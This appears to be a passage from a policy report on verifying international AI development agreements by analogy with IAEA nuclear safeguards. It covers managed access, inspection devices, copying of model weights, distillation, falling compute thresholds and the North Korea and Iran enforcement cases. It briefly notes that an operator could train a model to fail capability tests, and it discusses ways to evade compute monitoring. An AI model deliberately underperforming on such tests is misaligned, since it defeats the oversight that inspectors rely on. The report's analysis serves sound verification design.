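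### What a state may cover, and what it still owes

Under Article 7 of the Protocol, a state can request managed access, and the IAEA must then agree to arrangements that keep weapons-related know-how from spreading, meet safety and security rules, or protect commercially sensitive information. The state can choose to list in its declaration the places where managed access might apply.

Under the model text, a state can use these arrangements to hide the details of a machine from inspectors. But the arrangements must not stop the IAEA from doing what it needs to do for "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activity, or from settling the question that prompted the visit.

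The United States and the IAEA agreed on a list of possible measures. Staff may clear sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, including computers, and log off computer systems. They may also restrict instruments and samples to the purpose of the visit. In exceptional cases, only individual inspectors may enter certain areas.

At a nuclear plant, these measures often do little to hinder inspectors, because the evidence they need is separate from the secret. They can measure the enrichment of uranium in a cylinder while covers hide the centrifuges. In a data center, however, the covers would hide the computers that inspectors need to check.

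To protect secrets during the chip count, the operator of the imagined site could cover all 12,500 servers before the inspector picks 38 random entries from the chip list. Staff would then uncover only the servers that contain those chips, at most 0.3% of the total, and the inspector would read the serial numbers. If 8,000 chips were missing, the check would still have a 95% chance of detecting a shortfall. No similar solution exists for the job schedule, because an inspector who sees only a few random lines cannot tell whether they belong to one large run.

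### The American rules

*22 USC 8121*, part of the US law implementing the Protocol, forbids complementary access without the government's authorization and requires the government to send no more escorts than necessary. At private sites, the law bars staff from the Environmental Protection Agency and two workplace-safety agencies from taking part, presumably so that owners need not fear a general inspection. A data center operator might ask for officials who enforce competition or copyright law to be excluded in the same way.

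The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civil nuclear plants. Under its *IAEA inspections* (2008), a plant may not admit anyone claiming to be an IAEA inspector until the NRC has confirmed their credentials. An NRC employee then stays with the inspectors throughout the visit. The inspectors may take photographs but need the government's permission to take environmental samples.

Federal law also puts some records off limits unless the Protocol requires access. These include financial data other than production figures, sales data other than shipments, prices, personnel files and research data. If a site's owner refuses entry, the government needs a warrant from a judge, and the warrant can set a different scope for the visit.

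That list would exclude much of the evidence an inspector needs if it were copied into an AI law. Customers' bills, which could expose a false job schedule, are sales and financial data. A staff list is personnel data, and a company could plausibly call the entire record of a training run research data. The agreement would therefore have to specify which records inspectors may see, so that the exception for required records covers them.

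The national-security exclusion goes further than managed access. The United States can refuse to apply the Protocol wherever it alone decides that doing so would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance. States without nuclear weapons have no such right. According to the State Department's analysis, the U.S. government will use its right to keep inspectors from taking samples at current and former weapons-production sites.

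If an AI agreement between the United States and China included the same clause, either government could remove a data hall from inspection by declaring that it does classified work there. At the imagined site, a hall with 8,000 of the 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year.

### Why the secrets are harder to protect in a data center

To check a declared training run at a data center, inspectors need the model weights, the training data and the settings. These are also the operator's most valuable product, and together they would let a competitor repeat the run or skip it and use the weights directly.

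The imagined model's weights would also fit on a portable drive, although a thief would first need access to a server and the key to any encryption. The thief could then use them at once on ordinary AI chips, whereas someone who steals a centrifuge design still has to build and run thousands of centrifuges. The declared run at the imagined site takes about 56 million chip-hours, so the theft would save about $110 million in computing at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

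Searching inspectors as they leave would not catch secrets they can remember. An inspector might notice how the operator mixes its training data or connects its chips, and tell someone months later.

### The trade-off between assurance and security

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that states seldom agree to limit arms, even when doing so would save both sides money, because the access that would prove compliance often reveals other things, such as how to attack a base or how weak an army is.

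In their model, one state could arm in secret and another tries to detect it. Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating unattractive. Leaving out a small discount for later gains, the condition is:

λG − k ≤ (λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, G is what the cheat gains from success compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. Monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded with probability τ. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, which the cheat loses if caught.

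Suppose the effort has a 20% chance of success and costs a tenth of S. Monitoring must then catch at least 38% of unsuccessful efforts if success is worth three times S, and 63% if it is worth four times S. The other side therefore needs more access when the temptation to cheat is greater.

The second condition sets an upper limit on access. If monitoring reveals so much that the watching state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement, the other state will refuse access. When the first condition requires more access than the second allows, no agreement is possible. According to Coe and Vaynman, if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

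Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use these inspections to organize his overthrow. Because of the obstruction, inspectors could never give convincing assurance that the programs had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement covered only large warships, which other countries could count through espionage.

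The arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. In a later book that also stresses domestic politics, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can persuade states that expect deception to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

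Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for activities that are small, quick and similar to civilian work, since these require more intrusive inspection, and to get worse when other secrets are "colocated" with the thing being checked. A training run fits this description well, because it can pause in seconds, it uses the same chips as inference, and the operator's main secrets are on those chips. Governments can at least avoid adding military secrets by keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommends.

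### Daley's loop

Daley builds on Coe and Vaynman's argument. He recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections also gave each side a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

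Daley claims that in AI the familiar problems of verification interact "so that an improvement in one can worsen another". Giving inspectors more access exposes more secrets, but limiting it leaves doubt about compliance. Better AI software can find more violations in the same data, but also more secrets. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use any remaining doubt to demand more access, which starts the cycle again.

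If Daley is right, an inspectorate's archive becomes more dangerous with age. A government that agrees to hand over ten years of power readings trusts that nobody will develop software that extracts trade secrets from them. But Daley says only that an improvement can worsen another problem, and whether it does depends on the measure.

| Measure | What the inspector learns | What leaks | What the operator must trust | What the inspectorate must trust |
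|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escorted visit | Which chips are present and how they are connected | Layout, suppliers, anything a skilled visitor notices | The inspectors' discretion | That escorts and covers hide no violation |
| Inspector-owned power meter | Whether a large run seems to be under way | When runs start and stop, and roughly how big they are | That the meter records and sends only what both sides agreed | That nobody has bypassed or altered the meter |
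| Device that answers yes or no | Whether the readings crossed an agreed line | Very little per answer | That the device has no hidden memory or transmitter | That the operator has not rigged the answer |
| Mutually verified data center | Whether the operator's records are true | Nothing if it works, possibly everything if someone breaks in | The building's hardware, software and guards | The same hardware, software and guards |

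### Escorts

Escorts can keep inspectors away from an open screen, but they cannot control what an expert infers from seeing the racks. Daley's argument is strongest here. To recognise a false job schedule, an inspector needs to know how large training runs work, and most people with that knowledge have worked for an AI company or could do so later. A more skilled inspector is better at detecting violations but also learns more secrets.

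The Protocol has two safeguards against inspectors leaking secrets. Article 11 gives a state three months to reject anyone the IAEA appoints as an inspector. Article 15 requires the IAEA to have strict rules for handling confidential information, including conditions in its staff's employment contracts and procedures for breaches. Inspectors would still remember the methods they learned, so an AI agreement could also ban them from working for a competitor for some years after leaving the inspectorate. However, the ban would also discourage qualified people from applying.

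### Inspector-owned sensors

A power meter records much less than a person would notice. The site meter described earlier needs only two readings a second. At two bytes per reading, it collects about 126 megabytes a year and would need about 16,000 years to collect as much data as the two-terabyte weights file contains. Even a dishonest employee could not leak the weights through this meter by varying the site's power draw.

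A fast probe on a single chip is more worrying. At ten million samples a second, it collects two terabytes in about 28 hours. But Gargiulo and Kulp's detector lost little accuracy when it used only one sample in 256, and collecting two terabytes at that rate would take about 296 days. The slower rate greatly reduces exposure with almost no loss of detection, so Daley's loop does not apply to this choice.

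The meter would still reveal business plans, such as when the operator starts a large run, which competitors would like to know. The reference rule already makes the operator declare runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, so the meter would additionally reveal smaller runs and the pattern of customer demand. Delaying the readings or reporting only daily totals would better protect this information, but daily totals would hide the pulse that distinguishes training from inference.

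The drafters would also have to change the Protocol's rules on communications. Article 14 obliges a state to protect the IAEA's official communications from its territory and allows the agency to use satellite links. A data center operator would not accept a sealed box with its own satellite link beside its servers, because it would want to see every byte the box sends. The inspectorate would want to know that nobody had changed those bytes. Giving the operator a copy of each message and having the device sign it cryptographically would meet both needs.

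Rosenthal and colleagues point out that under Article 6, inspectors at places the state has not declared need the state's agreement to use any technique beyond visual observation, sampling and radiation detectors. An AI agreement with the same rule would let a government refuse power meters at the sites where inspectors most wanted to use them.

### Devices that answer only yes or no

A stricter option is to keep all the readings inside the device, which compares them with an agreed limit and shows a green or red light. Each result reveals at most one bit of information, so a device that gives one result a day reveals at most 365 bits a year, or about 46 bytes.

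Even a few answers can reveal a lot if the inspectorate is free to choose the questions. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish more than a million possibilities, enough to work out the exact size of a run the operator never had to declare. Both sides would therefore have to agree on a fixed set of questions before installing the device.

The other weakness is false alarms. Even the earlier rule of ten flagged records in a day could produce up to seven a year across twenty compliant campuses. A red light does not show what caused it, and the operator could clear itself only by showing inspectors some of the records the device is meant to protect. This part of Daley's loop does apply, because keeping the readings secret leaves a doubt that only more access can resolve.

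Each side also has to trust the box. The inspectorate might have hidden a transmitter in it, or the operator might have rigged it to always show green. One remedy is to build ten identical devices and let the operator choose nine to take apart before installing the tenth. If the inspectorate doctored one of them, the operator has a 90% chance of finding it. The inspectorate can test the installed device with known training runs, as it would test Kimpson's monitor.

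The Oxford Martin report suggests that the two sides could also build the devices together in older chip factories. According to the report, this is easier than adding new functions to AI chips, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

### The mutually verified data center

Yes-or-no devices cannot check a training record, which has to be examined in full. Ben Harack and his co-authors at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative propose that a computer examine it in a neutral data center that the two governments jointly build, maintain and guard. This data center would be the trusted facility that many of the earlier checks require.

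First, equipment at the operator's site records a hash of the data and code behind each computation. The operator later sends the data and code themselves, encrypted, to the neutral site. Computers there confirm that the files match the hashes and then run the inspectorate's tests. Only the results leave the neutral site, so the inspectorate never sees the weights and the operator never sees the tests.

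Harack and his co-authors describe two ways to produce the hashes. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some current AI chips that shields data during processing and can prove which program the chip ran. The other puts separate devices on the network, as Cankaya and colleagues propose. The first could start sooner but depends on the chip manufacturer's security. The second uses familiar technology, but nobody knows how hard or expensive it would be to install on a large scale. Harack and his co-authors suggest using both, so that a cheater would have to defeat two independent systems.

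Even if the operator trusts the building, a malicious secret test program could read the weights and hide parts of them in its report. If each report can contain only "pass" or "fail", a thousand tests a year leak at most a thousand bits. The operator could also ask for software that both sides have approved to review the program inside the building.

A break-in at the neutral site would expose far more than any escorted visit. Re-running 100 segments of the hypothetical declared run requires 200 saved copies of the model, two for each segment, which total 2,400 terabytes. Each copy contains all the weights, so a thief would need only one. Because several companies and both governments would send their records there, the site would be one of the most attractive espionage targets in the world.

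The chips at such a site are the hardest part to trust. If they came from an American designer, China would have to rule out a hidden function, and the United States would have the same concern about Chinese chips. Taking apart a random sample works when inspectors are looking for thousands of missing chips, but it works badly here because one doctored chip in the right place might be enough to compromise the site. Harack et al. consider the design of such a site unfinished.

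The operator could reduce the damage from a leak by sending its files a year after the run. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, a rival could by then reproduce the $110 million run for about $37 million, so the stolen weights would be worth less. The other government would still receive the declaration before the run started, but it would have to wait until a year after the run to find out whether it was true.

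## What an inspector cannot see because the product is information

A thief who copied a model's weights would leave the original where it was, so neither the operator nor an inspector would find anything missing.

### Why the books still balance after a theft

Nuclear accounting works because a kilogram of plutonium can't be in two places. If someone takes 8 kg from a store of 100 kg, 92 kg remain, and the formula for material unaccounted for gives:

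(100 + 0 − 0) − 92 = 8 kg

Suppose an engineer at the imagined site copies the weights file to a drive and takes the drive home. The site started with one file, recorded no arrivals or shipments, and still has one file:

(1 + 0 − 0) − 1 = 0

If someone copied a model's weights a hundred times, the inspector's accounts would still show nothing missing. More careful measurement wouldn't help, because the accounts contain no error. A hash wouldn't help either, since the file on the server would still match it.

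Inspectors could catch a copy of a model's weights only as it left the site, and it is small enough to leave quickly. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion of them. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about new models, reported that the download was 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot compresses the weights to about 4.5 bits each, so Kimi K3 takes up less space than the imagined site's model, which has about a third as many weights at two bytes each. A connection of ten gigabits a second could transfer Kimi K3 in 21 minutes.

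### Copies already made

Training routinely creates copies of the model, 10,000 of them in the declared 30-day run described earlier. If the operator later promised to destroy the model, it would have to delete every copy, because a single remaining one would preserve it.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from MIRI, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A state that had erased every copy of a model's weights still could not prove it to a rival, because a blank drive looks the same whether or not another copy exists. Tamper-proof training logs wouldn't settle the matter, because someone might have reconstructed the weights from a chip's physical emissions. The developer could do this more easily than any outsider because it has the chips. By contrast, a state that dismantles a bomb still has the uranium, and inspectors can weigh it and compare the weight with production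 records.

Publishing a model makes the problem permanent. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, other countries can fairly easily notice when reactors, fuel, centrifuges or scientists cross a border, but very little can stop an AI model from spreading once its developer has released it. Barnett thinks the authorities might be able to stop stolen weights from spreading further if the thief had passed them to only a few people. It would be extremely difficult for the authorities to verify that they had succeeded.

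Whoever has the file still needs chips to use it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed for the imagined site, 64 chips draw about 100 kilowatts, roughly a hundredth of the power used by the smallest site a satellite search can reliably find.

### What the staff know

An engineer can carry a training method out of a building in their head. Inspectors would also struggle to detect many of the experiments that produce new methods, because they use so little computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an earlier study by Barnett of the innovations used in two language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these innovations with less than the capacity of eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Scher calls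 computing on that scale "effectively undetectable".

The other half needed more computing power. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and that some of the most important improvements help only at scale. A secret laboratory with one server could therefore develop many ideas but would struggle to find out which ones work at scale.

Scher lists 28 measures that might help governments check a ban on certain research, including rewards for whistleblowers, international search warrants and software that reviews a company's code and reports only violations. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough for inspectors to interview. Most of these measures are meant to detect ongoing research. They could not rule out that a country's engineers had learned a method years earlier, and no agreement could make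 the engineers forget it. Scher also expects AI systems to do much of the research themselves before long. They are easier to copy and harder to find than human researchers, although monitoring them raises fewer legal objections.

### Small runs that start from a finished model

Developers usually improve a model after the main training run with rounds of fine-tuning, also called post-training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules through chips, puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the main run's compute. One percent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run is 10²⁴ FLOP, which the imagined site could perform in under six hours.

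The operator could download Kimi K3, train it for those six hours and own an improved model without breaking the reference rule, because Moonshot did most of the computation on other chips in another country. If the rule doesn't count Moonshot's FLOP, the improved model never appears in any inspector's records. If it does, every company that adapts a large open model would have to file a declaration.

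Few drafters have dealt with post-training. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that only four specify thresholds. The outright limits on training in those four range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Only the MIRI draft treaty sets a number for post-training, which it would prohibit above 10²³ FLOP. A hundred chips running at half speed would reach that in 23 days, so the limit would be hard to enforce outside declared sites.

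### Learning from another model's answers

A developer can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Suppose the developer collects ten billion tokens of answers and trains a model with 100 billion weights on them. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP

A single eight-chip server at half speed could do that in about 17 days, and the imagined site could do it in two minutes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that distillation and the reuse of existing models can give comparable capabilities with substantially less compute, which may keep developers below the thresholds.

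If a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, inspectors at the site running the stronger model would see a customer asking questions and the power draw of inference. Marks in the training text can sometimes reveal where the new model learned something, as described in the section on environmental sampling, but only if inspectors can question that model.

### What a model can do

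Two training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP on the same chips can produce one model that is good at translation and another that is good at breaking into computers. The difference comes from the data and methods, which an inspector cannot determine by counting chips or measuring power use. Belfield explains that governments use compute thresholds partly because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it.

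Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compared inspection rules across 33 arms control treaties in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* They argue that an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemical weapons inspector can check whether a substance is present. They also note that the procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have stayed largely the same since 1997, while AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so an AI inspectorate would have to keep revising its procedures.

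Inspectors could test a model, perhaps in the neutral data center. A test can show that a model is able to do something, but a failed test is weaker evidence that it can't. The inspectors may have prompted the model badly, or the operator may have trained it to fail. A few hours of fine-tuning afterwards could supply the missing skill. The model might also succeed if it had more computing time for each answer.

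Inspectors can also test only the models they know about, but Scher suggests checking those models for improvements that the organisation's declared work cannot explain. An unexplained improvement would be a reason to ask what else the organisation had been doing, much as unexplained particles were in Iran.

### How a fixed threshold weakens

If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, the result of a 10²⁶ run needs, after three years:

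10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The whole imagined site could do that in 21 hours instead of 23 days.

Estimates of the rate vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, relying on a 2024 study, gives a range of twofold to sixfold, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. The table shows how each rate would affect a 10²⁶ threshold over three years, with the chips running at 40% of full speed.

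| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP for the same result after three years | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|
| No fall | 10²⁶ | 8,000 chips for a year |
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 990 chips for a year |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 290 chips for a year |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 37 chips for a year |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | One chip for two weeks |

A 60-fold rate seems unlikely to last three years. But even the range from two to six makes a treaty hard to draft, because inspectors in 2029 might need to look for a thousand chips or only a few dozen.

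Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) groups models by estimated capability, picks out those that used less training compute than any earlier model in the group, and fits a line through them if there are at least three. Few models pass this filter, so the line may rest on only three points and can shift a lot when a fourth is added.

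*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether this progress depends on the passage of time at all. Most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 may have come from adopting the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and from rebalancing model size against the amount of training data. Both changes help large training runs more than small ones, so the gains may have depended on growing computing budgets. If so, an agreement that held budgets steady would also slow this progress, and a small hidden run would gain less from it than the table implies. The evidence is partly extrapolated and stops in 2023.

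In the policy brief *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, Kamel (2024) writes that the significant quantities of nuclear material used in safeguards are fixed, but an equivalent amount of compute "will always be a moving target". A skilled designer can build a bomb with less plutonium than a beginner needs, but plutonium has not become three times as effective every year, as compute has.

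Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. Belfield describes a 10²⁶ threshold meant to rise over time so that it covers only a handful of the most advanced systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, so a threshold that kept pace with them would pass 10²⁸ after three years. To keep covering every model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ today, it would instead have to drop to 4 × 10²⁴ over the same period. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

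A rising threshold would be enough for Daley's bargain, which needs only early warning of the largest runs. But a treaty meant to keep a dangerous ability from spreading needs a falling threshold, which will eventually cover clusters that inspectors can't find.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyzes two countries that agree to stop advancing their best AI models while chips continue to accumulate. The longer the pause lasts, the less time a country that secretly resumed work would need to overtake the frozen frontier, and the less time the other would have to respond. In one worked example, cooperation remains in both countries' interest only until month 18.9. That month depends on the numbers Gan chose, but the shrinking response time follows from the growth in compute.

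### The case against the nuclear model

Ian Stewart, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, made an early case against copying the IAEA after OpenAI proposed something like it. *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) accepts that safeguards give real confidence about nuclear material, but objects that nobody had yet established how AI would cause a catastrophe. States built the nuclear system because they agreed on what they feared, and Stewart thought they would need a similar consensus before acting together on AI. According to Digital Watch's summary of his article, *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, he also argued that AI is hard to safeguard like nuclear material because it is intangible, and that private companies dominate the field. He wanted researchers to identify specific ways AI could cause a disaster before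 devising controls.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn criticized the comparison more broadly, for three reasons, in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

Nuclear technology has one overriding military use and supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry. AI also has no ingredient like plutonium that a group of suppliers can withhold. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken many advanced ones into China despite export controls, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese manufacturers to catch up eventually. Finally, a state either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and having even a crude one changes how other states treat it, whereas AI becomes a little more valuable with each improvement, as engines and electricity did.

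They describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel" and conclude that a cartel with nothing to withhold will fail. They would focus on technical standards and existing regulators, with bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization as models. They concede that superintelligence, if anyone built it, might give its creator a lasting lead and so make AI more like nuclear weapons.

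The third argument weakens the case for inspection the most. The IAEA can focus on detecting the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium because a state that diverts 1 kg is still far from a weapon. If AI's value rises smoothly with the amount of training, there is no amount of hidden training at which a violation goes from harmless to serious, so any threshold the parties choose is partly arbitrary.

The argument about withholding matters less here because the reference rule requires only a declaration and could continue without a cartel. Safeguards, unlike export controls, are meant to check on states that already have the material. Smuggling is still a problem, because an inspector can't count chips that entered a country without records.

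### What the replies establish

The IAEA cannot inspect know-how either, so no inspector can certify that a country's physicists don't know how to build a bomb. Secrecy has not contained that knowledge. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's study of how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project. Safeguards still work because a country cannot turn a design into a bomb without fissile material.

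The reply works only if AI knowledge is also useless without some material. For training, that material is chips. A rival who has learned every method at the imagined site still needs 8,000 chips and a year for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, at least until better methods reduce that number.

They meet it less well for running a finished model. According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Someone with a copy of Kimi K3 and 64 chips has about a 1,600th of the imagined site's hardware, so they could not replace the site's business or run millions of copies of the model at once. That limit gives real protection against some dangers but almost none against a thief who wants one set of instructions for making a pathogen.

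Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that the comparison is "better than many people think" because computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones. He points out that there is only one TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips, and one ASML, which makes the machines TSMC depends on. Belfield similarly reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Horowitz and Kahn reply that the concentration is temporary, and neither side can prove its forecast. Barnett wants governments to restrict the sale of chip-making equipment to preserve this concentration.

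Brundage calls what inspection would leave unsettled the last mile. Inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centers and the ten most capable models, but tracking the top hundred would be much harder. They might also never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature because the feature was slowing the automation of the company's research. Brundage borrows the idea of breakout time, the interval between a state's decision to build a nuclear weapon and the weapon's completion. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep this at around a year. For AI, he thinks some important changes might take hours or even seconds, though he doesn't claim to know. He hopes trustworthy AI auditors could eventually watch for such changes.

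Two other replies defend the comparison without claiming that the technologies are alike. Hatz found that many of the 43 works use nuclear history to identify what would fail for AI, a purpose for which differences matter as much as similarities. Krawec objects that critics usually reject an "IAEA for AI" as an organisation without looking at the individual tools. Stewart is right that models are intangible, which is a reason against material accounting for weights but not against random checks of chip serial numbers.

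### Activities at a place, and possession of a file

The disagreement becomes easier to handle if each promise in an agreement is taken separately.

| What a government might claim | What inspectors could do about it |
|---|---|
| "This declared run used 10²⁶ FLOP" | Confirm it by re-running a sample |
| "No undeclared run above the threshold took place at this site last year" | Support it with logs, meters and chip-hours, though a slow run might escape them |
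| "This model can do a certain task" | Confirm it with a test |
| "This model cannot do it" | Report only that their tests failed to bring it out |
| "We have deleted the model" | Confirm that particular drives are blank |
| "Nobody else has a copy" | Nothing |
| "We have no model with this ability" | Nothing, beyond testing the models they are shown |

The first two claims are about an activity at a known place, and inspectors have a method for checking each. They can't confirm the claims about possession or the absence of an ability.

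Nuclear treaties also contain promises of that kind, such as the NPT's ban on possessing a bomb. The IAEA checks that ban by monitoring nuclear material, which works because the material stays inside a weapon for as long as the weapon exists. Monitoring compute can serve the same purpose only while a model is being trained. Afterwards the chips go back to serving customers, and the model file no longer depends on them or on the building.

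An agreement aimed at a dangerous model would therefore have to stop it before training ends. Barnett reaches the same conclusion. He works for an institute that wants development halted, but the argument about copying does not depend on that. Once the model exists, inspectors can only look for someone running it. For a model like Kimi K3, that could mean searching for clusters of 64 chips, when it was already uncertain whether inspectors could find hidden training sites with 8,000 chips.

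## Who would inspect, and what follows a refusal

When nuclear inspectors can't see something, the IAEA's staff describe the gap in their knowledge, a board of governments judges what it means, and the UN Security Council decides whether to act.

### From a visit to a finding

Inspectors can settle very little in one visit, so the IAEA's analysts compare three kinds of information about the whole state: what the state declares, what inspectors find in the field, and what the agency learns elsewhere, for example from satellite images, trade records or other governments. If two of these disagree, the agency can ask the state to explain the difference.

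At the imagined site, the operator might declare 100,000 chips, and a random check might find every listed chip in place. If the manufacturer's records showed that it had delivered 108,000, the inspectorate could not account for the other 8,000 from the declaration or the visit. The operator might say it had resold them, and the inspectorate could check that against the buyer's declaration.

The wording of the IAEA's yearly conclusion about a state depends on how much the agency could check. Only the "broader conclusion" covers all of a state's nuclear material. For states that do not receive it, the agency vouches only for the declared material, and sometimes reports that it cannot do even that. An AI inspectorate would need wording that distinguishes "the declared runs were reported accurately" from "there were no undeclared runs".

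If the agency's staff find a breach, the director general takes it to the Board of Governors, where 35 member states vote. Under the IAEA's statute, a Board that finds non-compliance "shall report" it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article, points out that the Board has wide discretion over when to make the finding and how long to delay the report. The Security Council can then impose binding measures, but only with nine votes in favour and no veto from a permanent member. The IAEA's own penalties are mild. It can withdraw assistance or suspend a state's membership rights.

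### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992. The following month it declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams.

Inspectors took swipe samples at the plant in Yongbyon, and laboratories dated the plutonium by measuring its americium. The formula in the section on environmental sampling gives about 0.05 americium atoms per remaining plutonium-241 atom one year after purification, 0.10 after two years and 0.16 after three. The samples pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea had therefore produced plutonium that it had not declared, but the samples could not show how much.

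The agency wanted to examine two places that, judging by American satellite photographs, held waste from the undeclared work. North Korea said they were military sites unconnected with its nuclear program. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection, which the older agreement allows when the agency considers a state's information inadequate. North Korea refused. The Board gave it a month to comply, and on 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the NPT.

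On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Council's resolution in May called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, after talks with the United States. A year later it unloaded the fuel from its reactor so quickly that inspectors could no longer work out the fuel's history, which could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had left out of its declaration.

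A deal with the United States in October 1994 froze the plants at Yongbyon under IAEA supervision. In return, North Korea was to receive fuel oil and two power reactors. It did not have to let the agency investigate the old plutonium until much of the reactor project was complete, and the project never got that far. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT again in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after that test.

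The technical work took less than a year and produced enough evidence to contradict North Korea's declaration. The agency never learned how much plutonium the country had separated before 1992, because North Korea had less to lose by refusing the visit than from what the visit might have revealed.

About seven weeks passed between Blix's request and the report to the Security Council, which is fast for diplomacy. In that time, the imagined site could complete two training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP if it did nothing else.

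### Iran, 2003 to 2026

Iran was able to stop applying its Protocol, which it signed in 2003 after the discoveries at Kalaye Electric but never ratified. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iran and the Additional Protocol* (2015), a fact sheet updated in 2022, Iran applied the Protocol until 2006 and again from January 2016, as part of its nuclear deal with the major powers. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions. In February 2021 Iran's government stopped applying the Protocol, as parliament had required.

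Before Iran withdrew the agency's right to collect samples, inspectors visited undeclared places in 2019 and 2020 and found uranium particles that Iran never explained to the agency's satisfaction. On 12 June 2025, more than four years after the withdrawal, the Board found Iran in non-compliance because of those particles, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

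Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran had just declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The attacks prevented an inspection planned for 13 June, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). In late June Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law. Its stated reasons were the agency's failure to condemn the attacks and concerns about safety, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

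Iran has since admitted inspectors to some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power station, but not to the bombed ones. It also has not accounted for its most sensitive material. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which could contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

The Board postponed its report to the Security Council three times before voting to send one on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and both can veto sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

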